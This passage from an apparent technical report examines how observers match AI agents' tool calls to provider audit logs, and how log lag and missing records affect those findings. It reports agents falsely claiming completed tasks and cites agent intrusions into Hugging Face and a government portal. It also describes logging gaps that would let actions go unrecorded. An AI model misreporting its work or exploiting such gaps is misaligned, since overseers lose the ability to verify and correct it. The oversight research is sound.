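Even the best key may match only some of the records a tool call caused. AWS runs an MCP server for its data platform SageMaker Unified Studio, and CloudTrail records both the calls to that server and the calls to other AWS operations that they trigger. Each request gets its identifier from the service that receives it, so the identifier returned to the agent does not identify the later requests. Counting every record as a separate tool call would also overstate the number of calls.

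When an AWS service makes a request on a caller's behalf, the record's invokedBy field contains the name of that service. Microsoft's services also send requests to one another. In an example from Petri's *Microsoft Entra Gets New Logging Tools for Agent and Service Monitoring*, a user opens a Word document inside Teams, and Teams then has to authenticate to Word. Microsoft now offers a log of these exchanges in public preview.

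An observer can find the remaining records by searching for the identifiers of the objects that the matched record shows the call created or changed. The later records this finds may identify further objects to search for. For example, if an agent uses Stripe to sign a customer up for a monthly subscription, the next month's renewal is automatic, so its events have no request identifier. The observer has to trace the new charge through its invoice to the subscription, and from there to the original request.

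Background jobs need the same treatment. An agent might deploy a function on Lambda, AWS's service for running small programs, and the function might delete files a week later. The deletion record could contain the function's role instead of the agent's. An optional field called inScopeOf can identify the function, and the observer can then look up who deployed it. If a colleague has since edited the function, the agent's call may no longer be the cause of what the function does. A cautious observer would stop attributing effects after the edit to the agent, unless the versions show that the edit made no difference.

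In a cascading deletion, the provider removes an object and everything that depends on it. The provider may record each removal or only the first. If it records only the first, the observer needs a list of the dependent objects made before the call, because those objects may be gone afterwards. A list of the backups stored with PocketOS's volume would have shown what else the deletion put at risk.

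### Many callers behind one account

*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out that when an agent works with a person's credentials, nobody can tell from any later log which of the two acted. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) proposes credentials that identify both the user who gave permission and the agent that acts. JSON Web Tokens, a common format for signed credentials, can hold the agent's identity in an "act" field. This would solve the problem only at providers that accept such tokens and copy both identities into their logs.

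Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, shows the difficulty of a shared account through a teaching example with invented records. A firm's agent can email documents to outsiders, but company policy requires a person to approve the recipient and the attachment first. An authorization server records the approvals. Every external email must pass through a mail gateway, which records the delivery and a hash of each attachment. The firm owns the gateway, but it stands in for a provider here because the agent can't write to its log. The agent also keeps its own signed log, in which each entry contains a hash of the previous one.

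The three records agree for one email. The server recorded the approval at 10:02:11. Four seconds later, the gateway recorded a delivery to the same recipient, with an attachment hash that matches the agent's entry.

In a later scenario, the gateway shows four external emails with attachments from the agent's account, but the agent's log contains only three. The log's signature and hash chain are valid. The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that bypassed its log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the account. The server has no approval for the fourth email, which fits all three explanations.

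Zhao therefore classifies the fourth email as undecidable. If two possible histories leave the same records, a rule that uses only those records must give the same answer for both, so any definite answer would be wrong in one of them. Here, the agent sent the email in one history and a colleague sent it in the other, so attributing it to the agent because the account belongs to the agent would be a guess.

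The valid signature does not help, because it authenticates only the entries in the log. Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, about a program that keeps such logs for agents, gives the example of an operator who deletes an embarrassing day and recomputes the hashes, leaving a shortened log that passes the check. An outside witness who regularly stores the number of entries and the latest hash could expose the deletion, but not an action that the agent never logged. Zhao also cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in a log kept by an agent's own software. The hash chain flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

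If the gateway stored an identifier for the program that submitted each message, the observer could tell whether the agent or a colleague on the same account sent the fourth email.

### How providers mark agent traffic

Some providers now mark agent activity in their records. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* describes how GitHub marks activity by its own agent, Copilot. AWS marks requests that come through the MCP servers it hosts, and Microsoft marks activity by agents registered with Entra ID, its identity service.

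| Mark | What it identifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub: actor_is_agent, agent_session_id, user | That an agent acted, its session if there was one, and the person who started it | Which tool call in the session caused the event |
| AWS: aws:CalledViaAWSMCP | The AWS-hosted MCP server that forwarded the request | Which agent sent it, and whether requests by other routes came from agents |
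| Microsoft: agentType, with the agent's identifier | A registered agent identity | Whether an ordinary app or user account had an agent behind it |

On GitHub, enterprise owners can view 180 days of agent events by filtering for Copilot as the actor. Copilot's commits list Copilot as the author and the person who gave it the task as co-author. Each commit now also links to the session's logs, a change GitHub announced in March (*Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs*, 2026).

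GitHub's usage reports used to put all agent activity into effectively one category, but GitHub's *Copilot usage metrics API adds agent app activity* (2026) introduced a stable identifier for each recognised agent app from another company. The reports count sessions and interactions over 1 or 28 days, so they can show that an agent was active but not which change it made. An agent that runs on a developer's laptop and uses the developer's own access token may not be marked as an agent anywhere.

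AWS's markers show the route a request took, though AWS presents them as a way to separate AI actions from human ones. Its workshop page *CloudTrail* has customers find the marker in their event data. Requests from an agent that runs AWS's command-line program directly don't get a marker, and requests from two agents that use the same hosted server get the same one.

The main AWS MCP Server also produces its own records, which are more useful for matching. Each contains a session identifier and an exact copy of the tool call's parameters. If the user signed in through OAuth, a common standard for granting access, the agent's later API calls also include the sign-in session. Tool names have a prefix on the agent's side (aws___retrieve_skill) but not in CloudTrail (retrieve_skill), so a program that compares them has to remove the prefix.

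Microsoft's agentType field distinguishes an agent from its blueprint (the template it came from) and from a user account created for it. Several agents can share a blueprint, so an observer should match on the agent's own identifier. Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether audit logs distinguish agents. A Microsoft FAQ states that they don't by default, although the newer log format has a field for this. According to the FAQ, logs of requests to Microsoft Graph, the company's general API, don't separate agents from other applications either, so an observer has to combine them with sign-in logs. Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic* warns that existing monitoring rules don't recognise the new values.

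In *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, Graeber shows how to combine the logs to trace an email. In his scenario, an agent identity called Agent001 sent the email on his behalf on 8 May 2026. The mail record contained the agent's identifier and his user name. He used a client request identifier from that record to find the matching Graph request, and a token identifier to find the sign-in record, which contained the agent's name.

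Matching these records by IP address or time could have given the wrong result. The mail record gave an IP address that belonged to Microsoft, while the Graph and sign-in records had the real one. The mail record also gave the token's issue time as 15:21:45, five minutes before the time in the sign-in record for the same token, so a search within a narrow time window would have missed the match. The logs list the calling program as PowerShell, a command-line tool that a person can use with an agent's token. A record marked as an agent's therefore shows which credential was used, but not whether a language model chose the action.

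### Tracing an agent back to its operator

All these methods assume that the observer has records from both sides of the call, but no single party has both when another organisation runs the agent. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), those affected can see what the agent does but not which account it belongs to, while the company that hosts the agent's language model can see the account but not the agent's actions. The paper proposes that an investigator send the company content that the agent had taken in, along with a narrow time window, so that the company can search its logs for model calls containing that content.

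Two investigations from 2026 give an idea of how long it can take to connect records to their cause. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. Hugging Face had not yet determined which model was behind it, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. OpenAI was investigating an incident of its own. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* recounts that on 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials OpenAI had found. Hugging Face had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

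The connection came four days after the disclosure. *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, from Tom's Hardware, puts it about ten days after the intrusion. A credential known to both companies served as the matching key, though neither had planned this. OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

The other case took much longer. Infosecurity Magazine reports that an OpenAI agent accessed non-public files on an Australian government portal on 18 June, and that the agency concerned, Services Australia, received notice on 10 September, 84 days later. That period includes discovering the access, connecting it to the agent and deciding to notify the agency, so the matching may have taken only a small part of it.

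## How long provider records take to arrive

An observer who looks for the record of a tool call too early may find nothing and wrongly conclude that the call changed nothing. The effect may still be unfinished when the provider replies, and there may be a lag between the effect finishing and its record becoming readable.

Google Takeout exports a copy of a user's data. According to Google, the record that an export has started appears within a couple of minutes, while the record that it has finished can take many days, depending on how much data there is. Most of that wait is presumably the export itself. An observer who read the log ten minutes after an export began would learn that someone had started it, but not whether it had finished.

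If an effect takes time D to finish after the reply, and its record then has a lag of L, the observer can read the record of the finished effect at time

T = D + L.

A record of the request can appear much sooner, about two days sooner for a Railway volume in its 48-hour queue.

### An experiment on effects that finish late

*When the Consumer Is an Agent* (Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski, 2026) tested how often an accepted call is mistaken for a finished effect in Onedata, which combines independently run storage sites into a single file service. A change at one site takes time to reach the others, even when every part of the system is working.

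The agents had two tasks, each with a 30-second deadline. The placement task was to copy a file to a named site and confirm that it had arrived. The deletion task was to remove a file from every site and confirm that it was gone. Seven language models attempted each task eight times, for 56 trials per task. In another 56 placement trials, the researchers delayed transfers to the target site by 35 seconds, so no copy could arrive in time, although the calls succeeded and the service's health signals stayed green.

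A separate program read the state of the service every three seconds until the deadline. It counted a placement as successful if the target site held the right number of bytes, and a deletion as successful if the file's path was gone and no site held its data. The agents never saw these readings. The researchers compared the program's results with those of four simpler ways to decide that a task is complete. The table lists how many missed deadlines each simpler method counted as successes.

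| Basis for the decision | Placement (23 missed) | Placement with added delay (56 missed) | Deletion (16 missed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 21 | 37 | 12 |
| No failed call and no health alarm | 14 | 47 | 11 |
| A language model's reading of the agent's transcript | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| One reading of the service's state when the agent reports | 1 | 0 | 9 |

The transcript judge made few of these errors because it accepted little. It did not accept 20 of the 33 successful placements or any of the 40 successful deletions.

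A single state reading worked well for placement but not for deletion, possibly because it shows whether a file is gone but not when it was deleted. A deletion that finished after the deadline could therefore pass.

The experiment read the service's state directly rather than through audit logs, so it provides no figures for log lag. Its closest equivalent to an audit log is the check on calls and health signals, which relies on whether the service accepted the request. That check accepted 47 of the 56 delayed placements. A log of only requests and immediate replies would probably mislead an observer in the same way.

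In 19 of the 23 missed deadlines in the normal placement trials, the file never arrived because the agent had not requested a transfer or had named the wrong target. Some models gave a site's display name where Onedata needed an internal identifier, and the service accepted the call but changed nothing. The other four files arrived late because the transfers were slow, though the paper's breakdown of the agents' false reports counts five late files.

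In 20 of the 21 false reports, the agent had read something back from the service before reporting. In six cases, the agent reported success even though the reading showed an empty target. Five agents assumed the file had arrived because the transfer job was submitted successfully, and four read the parent folder's size instead of the file's.

In the recordings, 37 copied files arrived while the program was monitoring. None arrived within 10 seconds of the start of the task, but 15 (41%) had arrived by 20 seconds, 33 (89%) by 30 seconds and 36 (97%) by 40 seconds. These times include the agent's deliberation, so the transfers themselves took somewhat less time. A single check at 20 seconds would still have missed more than half of the files.

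The researchers then ran new trials in which the agent's report counted only after the program had confirmed the result. If the file was missing but the agent had sent a valid request in time, the program waited and checked again. If the agent had not sent a valid request in time, the program let it try again with the correct target. Of 112 placement trials, half of them with the added delay, 109 ended in a confirmed copy and three remained unresolved. Later readings contradicted none of the 109, which puts the true error rate below about 3.4% with 95% confidence. All 50 deletion trials ended in a confirmed deletion. Waiting cannot produce a copy that was never requested, so waiting alone would have completed at most 40 of the 56 placements without the added delay.

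In a separate comparison, giving agents the exact target, condition and deadline reduced missed deadlines from 23 to 8, but the agents still reported the task as complete in six of those eight cases. These rates come from one service, two tasks and one kind of fault, and other services will have different delays. On any service, an observer who can read the current state should read it more than once.

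### Lags that providers publish

Several providers publish figures for the second delay, but the type of figure varies. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files* gives an average, which AWS does not guarantee. Microsoft's *Search the audit log* gives a typical range, which Microsoft does not commit to because problems such as a server outage can delay records. Snowflake's *Account Usage* gives approximate maximums for the views (tables of past activity) in Snowflake's data warehouse. Contentful's *Introducing near real-time audit logs* announces an approximate figure for a new service that sends records to a customer's own storage.

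| Provider and record | Published lag | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AWS: CloudTrail | About 5 minutes on average | Since March 2023 |
| Google Workspace: Drive, Gmail, Chat, administrator actions | A couple of minutes | July 2026 |
| Google Workspace: Calendar, Groups | Tens of minutes, sometimes a couple of hours | July 2026 |
| Google Workspace: token and OAuth events | A couple of hours (token), up to a few hours (OAuth) | July 2026 |
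| Microsoft 365: Exchange, SharePoint, OneDrive, Teams | Typically 60 to 90 minutes, longer for other services | January 2026 |
| GitHub: feed of public events | 30 seconds to 6 hours, depending on the time of day | Undated |
| Snowflake: account usage views | Up to 45 minutes to 3 hours for nearly all views, 12 hours for one | Undated |
| Contentful: audit log stream | About 5 minutes | August 2026 |

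Records of a single task can arrive at different times. Suppose an agent shares a Drive file with a client and then invites the client to a meeting. The record of the sharing should be available within a couple of minutes, but the record of the invitation may take two hours. An observer who checked for both after ten minutes could wrongly conclude that the calendar tool had done nothing. Google's summary reports are slower still. The report on files shared outside the organisation takes one to three days, so the underlying log is the better source.

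Google also warns that a few records will take longer than the published times and that some events never appear at all.

Snowflake's customers can choose between a fast record and a more complete one. The Information Schema views have no lag, but they leave out deleted objects. The account usage views include deleted objects and the time of each deletion, but they lag. If an agent deletes a table, an observer can see immediately that it is missing, and can see when it was deleted a few hours later. Records of recent queries arrive within 45 minutes, according to Snowflake's *Exploring execution times*.

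Small changes can take the longest to appear. Snowflake keeps a history of the data customers load into each table, and new loads normally appear there within 90 minutes or two hours. But the delay can reach two days if the table has had fewer than 32 change statements and fewer than 100 new rows since the history was last updated. An agent that loads a few rows into a rarely used table could easily stay below both limits.

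Published lags also go out of date. AWS's figure for CloudTrail used to be 15 minutes. GitHub's *Public events API delayed by five minutes* (2018) gave the public feed's delay as a fixed minimum of five minutes, but the delay now ranges from 30 seconds to six hours. Snowflake's *Improved data freshness for ORGANIZATION_USAGE premium views* (2026) reports that the typical lag of most premium organisation-wide views fell to about three hours on 24 August 2026. Many of those views had previously taken up to 24 hours. An observer who sets a waiting time from a published lag should therefore note the figure's date and recheck it periodically.

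The delay that matters lasts until the observer reads the record, so it includes time spent in the observer's own systems. Panther collects logs for security teams, and its *Why are my GitHub Audit logs showing a latency of 10-15 minutes* explains that GitHub's interface makes an event available after a few minutes and Panther's processing typically adds around ten more. Pausing GitHub's audit log stream for maintenance can add days. The customer receives the stored records after resuming the stream, and GitHub keeps up to seven days of them, according to its *Streaming the audit log for your enterprise*. If a customer's storage is unreachable, AWS keeps trying to deliver CloudTrail files for 30 days.

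### Measured lags

To choose how long to wait for records, an observer needs F(t), the share of records that have arrived by time t. The average or maximum delay is not enough. The observer usually has to measure F(t).

Cox (2023), in *How fast is CloudTrail today?*, measured how long CloudTrail events took to reach S3, using a week of records from the AWS accounts of Tracebit, the security company where he works. He defined each event's lag as the time between the event and AWS writing the file that contained it. The average lag was about two and a half minutes, half the published figure, and the 99th percentile was just over five minutes. Fewer than 1 in 3,000 events took longer than ten minutes, but the slowest took over 16 hours. Cox looked at the events that were hours late and found nothing unusual about them.

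The lag depended on how busy the account was. In the busiest AWS region (geographical area), delays averaged 2 minutes 44 seconds and were spread fairly evenly between zero and five minutes. In the quietest region, nearly every event took five minutes to arrive.

Cox inferred that the first event in a region starts a five-minute timer, and that CloudTrail buffers it with later events and writes them all to a file when the time is up. To test this, he sampled 1,000 events from each account and region and compared each event's lag with its position in its file. Later events in a file had shorter lags, as expected under this model. AWS has not confirmed the model to him, and the model does not explain the rare delays of several hours.

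The model has an awkward consequence for anyone who watches agents. Suppose other events occur at random times in the same account and region, at an average rate of μ a minute. The chance that the agent's event finds no timer running, and has to wait the full five minutes, is 1/(1 + 5μ). For any t under five minutes, the share of records that have arrived is then

F(t) = μt / (1 + 5μ).

When there are two other events a minute, 73% of records arrive within four minutes. That share falls to 40% when there is one other event every five minutes, and to almost none when the agent is working alone at night. Cox suggested making a harmless call every 30 seconds to shorten the lag in quiet regions, though he had not tried it.

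*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) describes a system that investigates intruders who touch decoy cloud resources, and it gives a newer figure: CloudTrail accounted for roughly 25 seconds of the delay between an event and the finished report. This is a single figure from a small test, and it doesn't show how long slow records take. Records held in a five-minute buffer would rarely arrive so quickly, so these may have come by a faster route than files in S3.

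In *What GitHub Webhook Latency Actually Looks Like*, Abaakouk measured how long webhooks, the notices GitHub sends about events, took to reach Mergify, a company whose software reacts to proposed code changes. On a normal day, half arrived within 28 seconds and 95% within 37 seconds, including a little of Mergify's own processing time. During a GitHub incident on 27 April 2026, the 95th percentile for check runs (the results of automated tests) rose to nearly 40 minutes. In other incidents, the 95th percentile for new and updated code proposals rose to five minutes for hours at a time.

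Abaakouk's early results also confused the two delays. Notices about review comments seemed to arrive an hour late because GitHub dates a comment from when the reviewer drafts it but sends the notice only when the reviewer submits it. Many late check runs came from outside test systems such as Jenkins, where a job could sit in a queue for fifteen minutes before posting its result. Mergify had attributed that wait to GitHub. Measuring lag requires knowing what each timestamp refers to, and some notices contain no suitable timestamp.

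### How long to wait before concluding that nothing changed

A record of a successful write can confirm that the agent's call succeeded as soon as the record arrives, provided the observer has matched it to the right call. If no record has arrived, the observer needs to wait, because one may still be coming.

Let q be the probability, before the observer looks at any records, that the call was a write, meaning that it changed data at the provider. The observer could estimate q from the share of earlier calls to similar tools that turned out to be writes. Assume for now that every write eventually gets a record, and that a call that only reads never produces a record of a write.

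There are two ways to see no record by time t. The call may have written nothing, which has probability 1 − q. Or it may have written something and the record is still on its way, which has probability q(1 − F(t)). By Bayes' rule, the probability that the call wrote, given that no record has arrived, is the second divided by the sum of both:

P(wrote | no record by t) = q(1 − F(t)) / (1 − qF(t)).

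The table gives this probability for three values of q.

| Share of records arrived, F(t) | q = 0.01 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.50% | 5.3% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 0.10% | 1.1% | 9.1% |
| 0.99 | 0.010% | 0.11% | 0.99% |
| 0.999 | 0.001% | 0.011% | 0.10% |

Waiting until half of the records have arrived helps little. For q = 0.1, it lowers the probability only from 10% to 5.3%, while waiting until 99% have arrived lowers it to 0.11%.

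The observer can also start from the risk p that is acceptable and solve for the share of records to wait for:

F = (q − p) / (q(1 − p)).

For p = 0.1%, a tool with q = 0.1 needs F = 99.1%, and a tool with q = 0.5 needs F = 99.9%. On Cox's figures, reaching 99.1% takes a little over five minutes, and reaching 99.9% takes less than ten. The acceptable risk should depend on the number of calls. If an agent makes a thousand calls and the observer accepts a 0.11% risk on each, about one write will probably go unnoticed at the time.

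The result is only as accurate as F(t). If an observer with q = 0.1 checks CloudTrail after four minutes and finds no record, the buffer model gives a remaining probability of 2.9% when there are two other events a minute. If the agent is the only one active, F(4) is close to zero, so the probability is still 10%.

Incidents have a similar effect. Ten minutes without a check-run notice would normally be strong evidence that GitHub had nothing to report, but it was weak evidence during the incident on the afternoon of 27 April. Because an incident delays many records at once, missing records for twenty calls may have a single cause and should not count as twenty independent observations.

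An investigator can check for such a delay by making a harmless call that is known to produce a record and timing how long the record takes to arrive. If that record is also late, the absence of a record for the agent's call is weak evidence that the call didn't happen. If it arrives on time, that suggests the agent's record is not just delayed, but does not prove it, because CloudTrail does not deliver records in order and the record of the agent's earlier call may still be on its way.

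For effects that finish late, F(t) has to describe the total time T, not just the lag. For evidence that a Railway volume is actually gone, F(t) is zero for the first 48 hours after the request, however quickly the records arrive.

The assumption of complete logging also matters. If some writes never produce a record, waiting longer cannot remove that part of the doubt.

### Findings that can be reopened

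CloudTrail's longest lag in Cox's data was about 200 times the 99th percentile. Holding every finding for 16 hours would catch fewer than 1 extra event in 3,000, and a future record could take even longer to arrive. Deciding after ten minutes and never checking again would miss those late events.

It is better to make a provisional finding early and reopen it if a record arrives. For CloudTrail, the observer might check after ten minutes, note that no write has appeared, and check again the next day. The finding should include the time of the check, the log checked and the assumed F(t), so that someone can revise it if the lag turns out to have been longer that day. It should also include the request identifier and any other matching keys, so that the observer can match a late record to its call.

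The first check should come early enough for someone to act on what it finds. If the record of a Railway deletion arrived after 90 minutes, there would be plenty of time to cancel the deletion, but after two days the time to cancel would be ending.

The program that collects the records also has to allow for late ones. If it runs every hour and searches only for events from the previous hour, it will miss a record that reaches the log 16 hours late, because the event time falls outside every later search. The program should either track which files it has already read or search a longer period each time, such as the previous two days. Overlapping searches return many records more than once, and AWS occasionally delivers an event twice, but the program can use event identifiers to discard both kinds of duplicate.

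## What provider records leave out

Some effects never produce a record that the observer can read, so waiting for one doesn't help, but at first the observer can't tell a missing record from a late one. The coverage c is the probability that an effect produces a readable record. It can be low because nobody turned on a required setting, because the provider doesn't log the operation, or because the logging software failed. An observer can find out about some of these gaps in advance, but not all.

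### Settings, licences and retention

CloudTrail doesn't log data events, such as file deletions, by default, and customers have to turn on logging separately for each type of resource. A company that logs file operations in S3 may therefore have no record of the rows an agent changes in DynamoDB, one of Amazon's databases. Customers can also limit logging to particular buckets or folders. In an example from AWS, a customer logs only one bucket, so an upload to a second bucket leaves no record. A trail that covers a single region also misses data events for functions and database tables in other regions. An observer can find these gaps by reading the trail's settings.

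Whether Microsoft 365 records an agent's action can depend on the licence of the account the agent works in. According to an older, undated guide from Practical 365, a site for Microsoft administrators, Microsoft created records of sent emails and of access to mail items only for users with a premium audit licence. The same email tool could therefore leave a record in one employee's account and none in a colleague's. Even with the licence, administrators had to turn on logging for some events, including searches.

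Microsoft has since relaxed these limits. In 2023, a hacking group broke into email accounts at US government agencies and took more than 60,000 emails from the State Department, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Critics objected that customers without premium plans lacked logs that might have exposed the intrusion sooner. Foley (2023) reported in *Microsoft to broaden access to cloud security logs following China e-mail hack* that Microsoft promised in July 2023 to give these customers wider access at no extra cost. The guide's list of premium events is partly out of date, so an operator should check the current terms for each account an agent uses.

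Records also expire, and may be gone before an investigation starts. Google keeps most Workspace log data for six months, but its email log search goes back only 30 days, and administrators can't extend either period. Microsoft raised its default retention period from 90 to 180 days after the 2023 attack, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs*. Services Australia received notice 84 days after an agent accessed its files. By then, a 30-day log would contain nothing about the access, while a six-month log would keep its record for about three more months.

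A search made after the retention period returns no records, even if the provider logged everything at the time. An observer who may need to reopen a finding should therefore copy the relevant records before they expire.

### Operations and effects outside the log

Providers document some of these gaps. For example, AWS states that Greengrass, its software for connected devices, doesn't log requests that it refuses. An observer would see what an agent changed through Greengrass, but not what it tried and failed to change.

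Gaps that contradict the documentation are harder to find. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes one in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building AI agents. Microsoft's documentation listed four administrative operations as logged by default, but on 29 August 2025 the researchers found that none of them produced a record:

- changing how users sign in to an agent, including removing the sign-in requirement
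- changing the settings for App Insights, a service that can log the agent's conversations
- sharing the agent with other users
- publishing a new version of it

The researchers reported the gap on 2 September, and Microsoft had fixed it by 5 October. In November tests, two of the four operations, the changes to sign-in and to App Insights, again failed to produce records. Microsoft prepared another fix, but in March 2026 its engineers said they could not reproduce the problem. The two records still appeared only sometimes or not at all then.

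The first two operations also reduce what gets recorded afterward. Copilot Studio records a user's conversation with an agent only if the user has signed in. Someone who removed the sign-in requirement, turned off App Insights and published the changed agent could have extracted its data anonymously, leaving no record of the changes or the conversation. An observer should therefore treat any call that can change logging or sign-in settings as a possible reason for later gaps in the records.

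Other effects happen in systems the provider doesn't run. Suppose an agent emails a contract to a client, and a program at the client's company copies it into a ticketing system. The sender's email provider can record that the message was sent, but it has no record of the copy. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a normal part of agent use. It says that outputs move into reports, emails and other systems that strip out information about where they came from, and that each company may have only part of the trail. The paper lists how several companies could combine their parts into one finding as an open problem.

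A company that relays a provider's records to the observer can also lose them. WatchGuard monitors Microsoft 365 accounts for its customers. On 24 January 2026, one of the tasks that deliver Microsoft's data to its monitoring service stopped working properly, according to WatchGuard's *Managed Services Update on M365 Monitoring Interruption* (2026). WatchGuard fixed the fault 56 and a half hours later. Only some of its detections depended on the missing data, and Microsoft's own alerts kept working. During the fault, a customer who relied on WatchGuard might have found no record of an agent's call even though Microsoft had recorded it.

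### The Microsoft log loss of September 2024

The largest documented failure began at about 23:00 UTC on 2 September 2024, after Microsoft changed its log collection service to address a limit in it. The change caused a deadlock in some of the programs that upload log data, meaning that parts of a program waited for each other and none could continue. According to Microsoft, quoted in a BleepingComputer report reposted by Digitpatrox, this happened when a program received rapidly changing instructions about where to send its data.

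Microsoft noticed the problem on 5 September. About two weeks later, its engineers began periodically restarting the affected programs or their servers, which restored some of the flow of records but could delay them. Help Net Security reports that part of the data is permanently lost. The table lists the services Microsoft named.

| Service | What was incomplete |
|---|---|
| Entra | Sign-in and activity logs |
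| Sentinel | Security alerts |
| Azure Monitor | Logs that customers had routed through it |
| Azure Logic Apps, Azure Healthcare APIs | Platform logs |
| Azure Trusted Signing | Records of signing operations |
| Azure Virtual Desktop | Logs in App Insights |
| Power Platform | Data in several reports, with minor discrepancies |

Sources differ on when the loss ended. Microsoft told customers that it lasted from 2 to 19 September, according to Petri's *Microsoft Loses Over Two Weeks of Security Logs for Cloud Services*. SC Media's *Microsoft customer security logs misplaced due to vulnerability* puts the end in early October. The workaround was only partly effective, so logs for some services probably stayed incomplete until Microsoft reversed the change. Outsiders can't easily settle this, because only certain administrators at customer organisations can read the final review announced in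 Microsoft's *Multiple Services* (2024).

The services kept running, so agents' calls still had effects while the records of those calls disappeared. The missing sign-in logs could also have made other records harder to use. For example, Graeber's method of tracing an email needs the sign-in record to find the agent's name.

Agreement between two records doesn't show that either is complete if the same fault could have affected both. In Trusted Signing, which puts digital signatures on software, the lost records also led Microsoft to undercharge customers. An observer who compared the signing log with the bill might have found that they agreed and wrongly concluded that the log was complete.

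Microsoft said it had notified every affected customer, but Cybersecurity Dive reports that security researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of two that had lost data without hearing from the company. A log may therefore be incomplete even if the provider has not announced a problem.

An earlier failure affected emails sent as, or on behalf of, another mailbox, which an email agent might well send. Microsoft's audit log missed some of these emails from 28 January to 26 March 2022. Microsoft disclosed the gap on 19 May, almost eight weeks after it ended, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Reveals Audit Gap for Delegate Send Actions* (2022). The cause was again a change to the logging software. An observer who checked an assistant agent's work against the log that February could have recorded several sent emails as calls that did nothing, and would have had no reason to recheck them until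 May.

The Copilot Studio and WatchGuard failures of 2025 and 2026 were narrower. The Copilot Studio failure affected four operations in one product, and the WatchGuard failure affected part of one company's monitoring for a weekend and the following Monday.

Records can go missing without any known fault. Google warns that some events may never appear in its logs, but doesn't say how often this happens or which kinds of event are most at risk. An observer therefore can't assume that c is 1 for Workspace and has to measure it.

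A search can also miss a record that exists. Microsoft 365 administrators can search the audit log in the Purview web portal, with a PowerShell command or through Microsoft Graph. Practical 365 found that the same search could return different results depending on the method, apparently because of bugs or limits in Graph. Microsoft may have fixed these since, but an observer who finds nothing with one method should try another before concluding that the record doesn't exist.

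### Missing records and shallow records

A log can contain an entry for every call and still not show what the calls did. Nian and colleagues measure these two problems separately. Their action coverage rate (ACR) is the share of relevant actions that left any trace:

ACR = relevant actions with at least one recoverable field / all relevant actions.

Record fidelity (RF) covers only the actions that left a trace. The records preserve some share of the fields needed to reconstruct each action's effect, and RF is the average of these shares.

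Suppose an agent sends ten emails, and reconstructing each one requires the sender, the recipient, the time and the attachment. The log records nine of the emails, giving the sender, recipient and time of each but not the attachment. The action coverage rate is 9/10 = 0.9, and the record fidelity is 3/4 = 0.75. If the log instead listed all ten emails but gave only the time of each, coverage would rise to 1 and fidelity would fall to 0.25.

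For a single kind of effect, c is roughly the action coverage rate an observer would expect over many calls. A missing record can make a tool that changes data look read-only. A shallow record shows that something happened, but may not show whether the user can undo it or whether it reached another party. CloudTrail's record of a published message is shallow because it hides the text.

Record fidelity gives every needed field the same weight, so a high value can be misleading. In the first version of the email example, three of the four fields are present, but nobody can tell from the log whether the agent sent out a confidential file. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant records contains, nobody can decide from those records whether the agent complied, however many events the log contains. They have not yet applied their full set of measures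 to a deployed system, so it is unclear what values are typical.

*DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) shows how much detail a shallow record can leave out. The study ran two models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, three times on each of 100 invented financial cases and measured how often the repeats of a case followed the same path. When the record contained only tool names, the rate was 69.4% for Terra and 66.9% for Sonnet. When it also contained the inputs and results of each call, the rates fell to 51.5% and 45.0%.

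In one case, Sonnet called the same four tools in the same order in all three runs. In the first run, it looked up past fixes under a slightly different name and found none. In the other two, it found an entry summarising 50 earlier cases. The three runs would look identical in a log that recorded only tool names.

### An experiment with deleted records

Khatchadourian tested whether repeated runs would reveal missing records, as an observer might expect if a faulty log recorded one call and omitted the next. The records came from the agents' own software, not from a provider, but the same reasoning applies to provider logs.

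On 6 September 2026, he ran two small models, Qwen 3.5 and Granite 4.1 3B, on eight invented accounting cases. In four cases, the agent needed three read-only tools to look up a ledger value, a statement value and the permitted difference between them. In the other four, the prompt contained these values and tool use was optional. Each model attempted each case three times, for a total of 48 runs. A component called the adapter recorded the name, inputs and result of every call. A separate component, the dispatcher, recorded each call as it finished, before the adapter wrote its record.

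In every case, a model's three runs produced the same decision and the same calls. Khatchadourian then made two damaged copies of each adapter record, one without the first call and one without any calls. He did not change the decisions or the dispatcher's records, and he applied several checks to all three versions.

| Version of the record | Agreement between repeats | Flagged by a check for required tools | Flagged by comparison with the dispatcher |
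|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100% | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| First call removed | 100% | 48 runs damaged, 24 flagged | 48 of 48 |
| All calls removed | 100% | 48 runs damaged, 24 flagged | 48 of 48 |

The repeats still agreed perfectly because they had all lost the same calls. A check of the record's format also accepted every version, since an empty list of calls is valid. The check for required tools caught deletions only in cases where the agent had to use those tools. Only the second record revealed every deletion.

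The same problem arises with an operation that a provider never logs. If an agent calls the operation twenty times, none of the calls will appear in the log, and that consistency may look like strong evidence that the operation only reads data.

The experiment does not show how often real logs lose calls, because Khatchadourian removed the calls deliberately. The adapter and the dispatcher also ran in the same process, so a fault there could have removed a call from both records. Neither would have recorded an outside effect that bypassed them. For an agent's remote calls, a separate system would provide a better second record. For example, an observer could compare the provider's log with the current state of the data or with a ledger that doesn't draw on the log.

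### What CloudTrail's digest files can prove

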